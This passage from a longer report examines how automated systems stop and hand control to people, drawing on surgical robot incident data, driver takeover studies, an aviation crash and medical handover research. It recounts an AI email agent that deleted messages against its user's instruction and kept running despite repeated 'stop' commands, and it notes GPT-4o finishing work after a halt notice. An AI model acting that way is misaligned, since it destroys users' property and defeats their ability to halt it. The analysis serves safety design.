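In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to search the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, though many of these had causes other than the robot.

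The table shows what surgical teams did about three kinds of problem. A team could take more than one action, such as restarting the robot and then giving up on it.

| Problem | Reports | Restarted the robot | Changed to another technique | Rescheduled the operation | Reports classed as injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 231 | 330 | 133 | 24 |
| Loss or blurring of the video | 275 | 53 | 145 | 94 | 18 |
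| Instruments moving or failing unexpectedly | 1,078 | 31 | 93 | 21 | 54 |
| All reports | 10,624 | 334 | 780 | 270 | 1,535 |

In total, 1,104 reports described an interrupted operation. System errors made up 5% of the reports but more than two-thirds of the restarts. In about 62% of system errors, the team finished by another method, such as open surgery. The robot's safe stop therefore depended on people in the room who could take over.

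Even with a full team, the stop could go badly. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of changing to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas pumped in to make room for the instruments escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame inadequate training and troubleshooting. Changing technique sooner might have helped, and so might practice handling this kind of error.

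Finding the fault before the first incision is better still. Teams detected 1,019 malfunctions before the operation began, and had to reschedule only 20 of those operations and change the technique in 2. This supports the advice in Anthropic's constitution to raise doubts before starting, though some of these faults may have been easier to fix than those found later.

The third row of the table covers a different danger, instruments that moved without the surgeon's command or wouldn't stop moving. A faster stop would clearly help in these cases. A robot that shut down at every irregularity would catch more of these movements but interrupt more operations. The right balance may vary with the type of surgery. Teams reported changing technique about 90 times per 100,000 operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, compared with 29 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and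 colleagues suggest that the first group is more complex and that surgeons have less experience using robots for it. Bleeding can also be harder to control in these operations, so the surgeries interrupted most often may also be the ones in which an interruption is most dangerous.

A newer but narrower study, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), found 546 problems with robot-assisted hip replacements in the same database from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failed during the operation in 304 of them (56%). A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still relies on Alemzadeh and colleagues for the most comprehensive data. Surgical robots have changed a good deal since 2013, so the older counts are a better guide to the kinds of interruption that occur than to how often they happen now.

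### An agent that kept deleting

Some tasks need no wind-down. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room and had to compress the conversation, a process called *compaction*. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says her original instruction was lost during compaction. The safeguard existed only as text in the agent's working memory, so it could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

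Yue's screenshots show her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to discard everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue had to run to the computer the agent was using. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine. The agent admitted it had broken her instruction and promised not to do it again.

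A hard stop was clearly right here. The agent had nothing to finish or make safe, because each deletion was a separate step and stopping between two of them would leave the inbox no worse than it already was. Stopping sooner would have saved more emails. The agent could have made its mistakes easy to reverse by moving the emails to a holding folder until Yue approved the deletions, but it would have had to do this before the stop.

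The agent's failure to respond resembles GPT-4o's behavior in the server experiments, where it finished its check after receiving a halt notice. But the explanation may be simpler. Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware said that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If so, Yue's longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary conversation. People can't be expected to remember the exact wording while watching their emails disappear, so an agent they control by phone needs a stop control on the phone that is as simple as an emergency stop button.

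It is also unclear why the agent was so persistent in clearing the inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that one reader blamed instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all the ones she could find, but might have missed one. Whatever the cause, a rule enforced outside the agent, such as permission to read emails but not delete them, would still have applied after the compaction.

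### How long a system can wait

The Cruise car and the email agent did harm by acting when they should have stayed still, while the Waymo cars did harm by staying still too long. Surgical robots can do harm either way. Much of the difference comes from how the surroundings change while the system does nothing. An inbox can be left alone indefinitely. A stopped taxi does little harm in the first ten seconds but may hold up hundreds of people after ten minutes, and a patient with an open wound may come to harm sooner than that.

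A system that isn't sure what has happened can compare the harm of a short wait with the harm its next action would do if its beliefs were wrong. Suppose that, for a self-driving car, blocking a lane for ten seconds while a person checks the cameras is worth −1, and pulling over with somebody under the car is worth −1,000. The car should wait if the chance that somebody is there is above 1 in 1,000. The chance is surely higher than that after any collision with an unidentified object.

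This comparison changes over time. If each additional ten seconds is also worth −1, a twenty-minute wait at a junction is worth −120, and the harm grows faster if other cars are stuck behind. By then it may be better to park, if the car has good reason to think the way is clear. A designer should therefore specify how long the system may wait and what it should do if nobody responds. After a suspected collision with a person, it may be best to stay still and call the emergency services, however long the road is blocked. In the Cruise case, a bystander called them, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors ever did.

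Concern for the aftermath can also mislead a machine with poor information. Cruise's designers had good reason to want their car out of traffic, because stopping in place after every collision could endanger the drivers behind it. But moving required stronger evidence of safety than staying still did. Likewise, a surgical robot should need stronger evidence to make a new cut for safety's sake than to keep holding a clamp.

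### What the reports leave out

The dragging in the Cruise crash was nearly left out of the official record. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day, and its report covered events only up to the car's first halt. Koopman notes that the ten-day report also omitted the dragging. Anyone who relied on those reports would have counted the crash as one in which the car braked hard and stopped, and would have missed the dragging, the most important fact for the design of a safe stop.

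Cruise's lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. They concluded that the evidence didn't show intent to mislead, since staff had tried to play the full video, though connection problems interfered in several meetings. Exponent's analysis is more useful on the stop itself, but it relies on data from Cruise, and large parts of the published version are blank. Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigators' reports present the company as favourably as possible. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation after Cruise had ceased operating. It repeats the company's statement that the updated software would have kept the car still, but it doesn't describe a separate test.

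Waymo's account gives the number of unlit junctions that its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck, how long they waited, or whether they delayed any emergency vehicles. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much the stoppages added to the congestion. The evidence in Yue's case is her own posts and screenshots, which are good evidence of what the agent did but not enough to establish why it ignored her.

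The surgical database is much larger, but it also misses many malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the reports, and people such as doctors and patients volunteered only 2%. Hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in the database. The gap is wider for operations in which surgeons changed technique. The database records about 1 such change per 2,200 operations, while the hospitals averaged about 1 per 110 for changes caused by a robot failure.

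The number of reports rose sharply after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and after press coverage in 2013, so the increase doesn't prove that the robots became less safe. Most reports of deaths contained little or no explanation. Even a complete report of an interrupted operation couldn't show what would have happened if the robot had carried on, and a stop that saved a patient from a faulty instrument may look the same in the records as a false alarm.

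One accident can reveal a fault in the way a car stops, but it is very weak evidence of how often the fault will recur, especially when such failures are rare. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles in total when the crash happened, so a few million more miles without an accident wouldn't have shown that the car was safe.

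Regulators could learn more by collecting records of harmless stops along with harmful ones. When NHTSA investigated hard braking by Cruise's cars, it obtained data on 7,632 incidents, most of them chosen because the car had slowed sharply, whether or not braking was warranted. Cruise's cars had contributed to a crash in 10 of the incidents, and 4 of those crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Similar records for cars waiting at junctions, or for agents halted mid-task, would need to include how long each stop lasted, what state the system left behind and who dealt with it.

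## Studies of handing control back to people

When a machine stops partway through a job, a person often has to finish it. In most of the system errors that Alemzadeh and colleagues counted, the surgical team completed the operation by another method. A *handover* is the transfer of control, along with the information needed to use it. Research on cars, aircraft and hospitals suggests that people usually receive control well before they receive that information.

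### Seconds to take the wheel

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies in which 4,556 people took over from an automated car. They defined takeover time as the time from the car's request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

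Some of this spread reflects drivers' choices rather than their abilities. The slowest group had a countdown of 60 seconds, so they had no reason to hurry. In experiments that compared two warning lengths, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds more with the longer one. They may have used the time to check the mirrors or adjust their position. The table gives some of the other differences that Zhang and colleagues found within experiments.

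| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no other task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
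| Audible warning, compared with a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

No more recent analysis is larger than this one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles but didn't calculate a new average. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found that heavier traffic was associated with faster takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect of traffic is still unclear.

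The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest and they are the ones most likely to crash. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit.

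Liang and colleagues suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. They looked at ten studies that had recommended a warning time. On average, drivers first acted after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds. More than two-thirds of the recommended time was therefore for what drivers had to do after first touching the controls. However, drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

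### Longer to understand the road

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured several stages of a takeover. They put 60 people in a driving simulator and gave some of them an absorbing task, such as playing Tetris on a tablet. After a request to take over, 90% of the most distracted drivers had reached each stage within these times:

- **3 to 4 seconds:** they had looked at the road.
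- **6 to 7 seconds:** they had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals.
- **7 to 8 seconds:** they had switched off the automated system.
- **12 to 15 seconds:** they had looked at a mirror and the speedometer.

UN Regulation 157 lets a car begin its emergency stop ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. By then, most of these drivers would have been in control, but some would not yet have checked what was behind them.

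A driver who has glanced in the mirror may still not understand the traffic. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going relative to their own.

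The Department for Transport study also ran its own tests with 87 drivers at two universities. Takeover times averaged about 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the activity, although one driver who had been reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds. A quick takeover was sometimes a bad sign. At University College London, only 12% of drivers who had been playing Tetris on a handheld phone stopped the game and put the phone away. Some were still glancing at it or trying to turn it off as they drove. Drivers rarely used their mirrors to see what was happening around them.

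At Loughborough University, 83% of drivers put the phone away. This may be because they had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, whereas the London drivers took control as soon as they touched the wheel or pedals. This explanation is uncertain because the Loughborough group had only 24 people and used a different simulator, but it would be easy to test.

Driving studies can't establish how long a surgeon needs, but the same stages apply. A surgeon might take hold of a clamp within seconds and still not know which vessel it is on, or why the robot put it there. Suppose the surgeon needs four minutes to reach the table, three to work out what the robot has done, and five to deal with the most urgent problem. A resting point is then safe only if the patient can wait at least twelve minutes, plus a margin in case the surgeon is slow to arrive. A hospital that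 allowed only for the four minutes it takes to reach the table would approve resting points where patients could be harmed.

### An autopilot that let go

A person may also take over just as the machine reaches the limit of what it can do. On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a propeller airliner with 29 people on board, was approaching Detroit on autopilot when a thin, rough layer of ice formed on its wings. As the plane slowed, the left wing lost more lift than the right, and the plane began to roll left.

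The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to correct the roll. In the 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the wheel moved further right while the plane rolled further left. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in *Embraer EMB-120RT* that the plane had rolled beyond 45 degrees when the stall warning came on and the autopilot disconnected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, the wheel then swung from right to left and the roll steepened to 140 degrees, leaving the plane more upside down than upright. The plane dived into a field, and everyone on board died.

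A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the right, and would probably have felt that something was wrong. The autopilot made this correction instead, so the crew had less warning of how much the plane needed. They then lost the whole correction at once, when the plane needed it most. The crew had some awareness of the problem, since they had added power as the roll increased, but the plane was already close to being out of control when they took over.

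The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the official investigation, gives the probable cause as the FAA's inadequate standards for flying in ice, including its failure to require safe minimum speeds, rather than the autopilot. The investigators' conclusions, reproduced in the FAA's *Comair Findings*, list the autopilot's disconnection as one of several factors in the roll, along with uneven engine power. The investigators also found that the crew probably hadn't noticed any significant ice. The NTSB had already made recommendations about upsets involving autopilots after earlier incidents.

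A surgical robot could create the same kind of trap. Suppose its clamp keeps slipping and the robot grips a little harder each time. The camera shows a dry wound, so the surgeon sees nothing wrong. If the robot stops when it can grip no harder, the surgeon takes over a clamp that is about to fail. Similarly, if a software agent keeps restarting a faulty payment service, customers may notice nothing until somebody stops the agent and the service stays down.

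To fix this, the machine should report how hard it is working as well as the result. The robot could show its grip as a percentage of the maximum and alert the surgeon at, say, 50%, when it can still hold the clamp while the surgeon gets ready. In a planned handover, it should keep holding until the surgeon confirms that they have the clamp. A hard stop gives no time for this, so the clamp would need to stay shut on its own.

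### Handovers between doctors

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and many hospitals have adopted a standard format for it called I-PASS. As *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* explains, the letters stand for the five parts of the handover:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far, and the current plan.
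- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back, so that both can check for misunderstandings.

The best-known test of I-PASS is a 2014 trial by Starmer and colleagues, which compared nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada before and after they adopted I-PASS. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients that better care would have avoided, fell by 30%.

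These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that I-PASS caused all of them. Errors might also have fallen because the trainees had gained experience, the hospitals had made other safety improvements, or people took more care when they knew researchers were counting their mistakes. A trial that randomly assigned some hospitals to keep their old handovers would have made these explanations easier to rule out. The programmes also introduced I-PASS as part of a larger package, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the list itself.

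Better handovers don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers from before the intervention and the 18 months after it. Eight of the nine elements they targeted got notably better, but they found no statistically significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections. Many things besides handovers affect those outcomes, so the study may have missed a small benefit.

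People also stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most obvious weakness of I-PASS and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. The same study found half as many communication errors. An AI agent can fill in a form every time, although it may still fill it in wrongly.

### What agents report when they stop

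Research on handovers from AI agents to people is much newer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies coding agents that reach a problem they can't solve and call for help. It says a useful report has to cover four things:

- **The blocker:** which operation failed, what it affected and what error came back.
- **Progress:** what the agent has finished, what remains and what it has checked.
- **The request:** exactly what help the agent needs.
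- **The resume condition:** something a person can observe that means work can continue.

Agents reliably reported what had broken but often left out what they had already fixed or checked. Someone taking over might repeat finished work or, more dangerously, rely on work that nobody had tested. The paper recommends that the form for these reports include specific questions about saved changes, unfinished work and checks.

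Other proposals add to this list. In *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a second agent monitors the first and, if the first fails, gives the user the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of why the first agent stopped. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a handover includes the next action and any rules still in force, and the task changes hands only after the recipient accepts it. Like the last step of I-PASS, this makes it less likely that work is neglected because two people each think the other is doing it.

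Rules need careful wording to remain binding after a handover. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) sets up a test in which one agent reviews a request that lacks a necessary approval, and a second agent, which can't see the full policy, relies on a handover note to decide what to do. The second agent should take a permitted alternative if the note records that approval is missing, but the test's basic rules allow it to go ahead if the note contains only a caveat. Similarly, a surgeon told to "take care with the clamp" might act very differently from one told "do not open the clamp until the artery is tied."

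A report may also be wrong. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reports on unfinished work with a log kept by the computer. People did part of a task under time pressure, with interruptions, and then wrote a report for whoever would take over. The log was precise but didn't record people's intentions. The reports explained their strategy but had gaps and memory errors.

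Bishop and colleagues built a system that compares the two sources fact by fact, marks where each fact came from and flags any conflicts. For 13 unfinished tasks, they estimated how much searching each version would save a successor and how much false information it would pass on. The combined version was more useful than either source alone. A language model's summary of both sources was about as useful as the combined version but passed on considerably more false information.

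The same method could check an agent's account of its own work, which matters most when somebody has stopped the agent because it seemed faulty. But if the surgical robot has mistaken one artery for another, its log will probably contain the same mistake as its report. The surgeon would also need the camera images, and should look at the wound before relying on the log or the report.

It is still uncertain how well people can resume an agent's work. Bishop and colleagues scored the reports but had nobody continue the tasks. KC and Budathoki did test successors, but the successors were AI agents, which can read a long log much faster than a person can. Their results suggest that a handover matters most when the first agent has just seen a test fail and begun to respond. Successors with only the files needed the most steps at that point, because the files didn't show what had failed or why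 the code had changed. An operator is also quite likely to stop an agent then, because something has visibly gone wrong.

### What a handover should pass on

These studies suggest that the person taking over needs to know the current state, the unfinished steps, the hazards, the deadlines and what can still be undone. What can be undone gets less attention in the driving and medical research, where people can rarely go back. It matters more for agents. A person who inherits a half-finished database migration, for example, has to decide early whether to finish it or roll it back, and KC and Budathoki's structured notes include a field for the risks of rolling back the work.

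The table applies the list to a surgical robot that somebody has stopped in the middle of an operation.

| What the surgeon needs | Example | Could staff recover it after a hard stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The clamp is on the artery, at 40% of its maximum grip | Mostly, from the robot's sensors and by looking |
| Unfinished steps | The robot has tied two of the three vessels | Mostly, from the log and by looking |
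| Hazards | The clamp has slipped twice, and the tissue behind it is fragile | Only if the robot has already recorded it |
| Deadlines | The tissue beyond the clamp needs blood again by 2:35 pm | Only if the log has the time when the clamp closed and the surgeons have set a limit |
| What can still be undone | The clamp can come off, but nobody can put back the tissue already removed | Partly, by comparing the log with the plan |

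The order of the information matters too. A surgeon with only a few seconds should see the deadline and the worst hazard first, just as I-PASS begins with how sick the patient is. A complete history is useful later. Bishop and colleagues found that reports beginning with outstanding needs used fewer words than exhaustive reports but conveyed about as much useful information.

The robot might have a minute to update this record during a wind-down, but it has no time in a hard stop, so the record has to be up to date already. *ADEPTS* (2025), a set of design principles for agents, similarly recommends that an agent track its progress throughout a task and show its status, so that the user can take back control. Saved machine state lets software resume, but a surgeon may not understand it, so it doesn't replace such a record.

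A separate program can write some of the record from the log after the stop, but it can't recover what the robot never logged. If the robot noticed that the tissue was fragile and worked more gently without logging the fragility, that warning could be lost when the power went off.

Keeping the record current takes some effort, so it raises the same problem as the staged plan. A robot with utility indifference would skip entries that were useful only after a stop, while one with Neutrality+ would have a reason to make them if it cared about the patient. The hospital could also take the choice away by having the control software block each new step until the robot has recorded the hazards and deadlines that step creates. This is like storing a compensating action before a step commits, except that the instructions are for a person.

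The hospital could check the record during the same simulator tests it uses for the resting points, by calling in a surgeon who hadn't been watching. It would measure how long the surgeon took to secure the clamp and, separately, how long they took to say correctly what remained to be done and what was most urgent. The tests would also give surgeons practice. Practice cut drivers' takeover times by about a second, and it might save much more time in an operating theatre.
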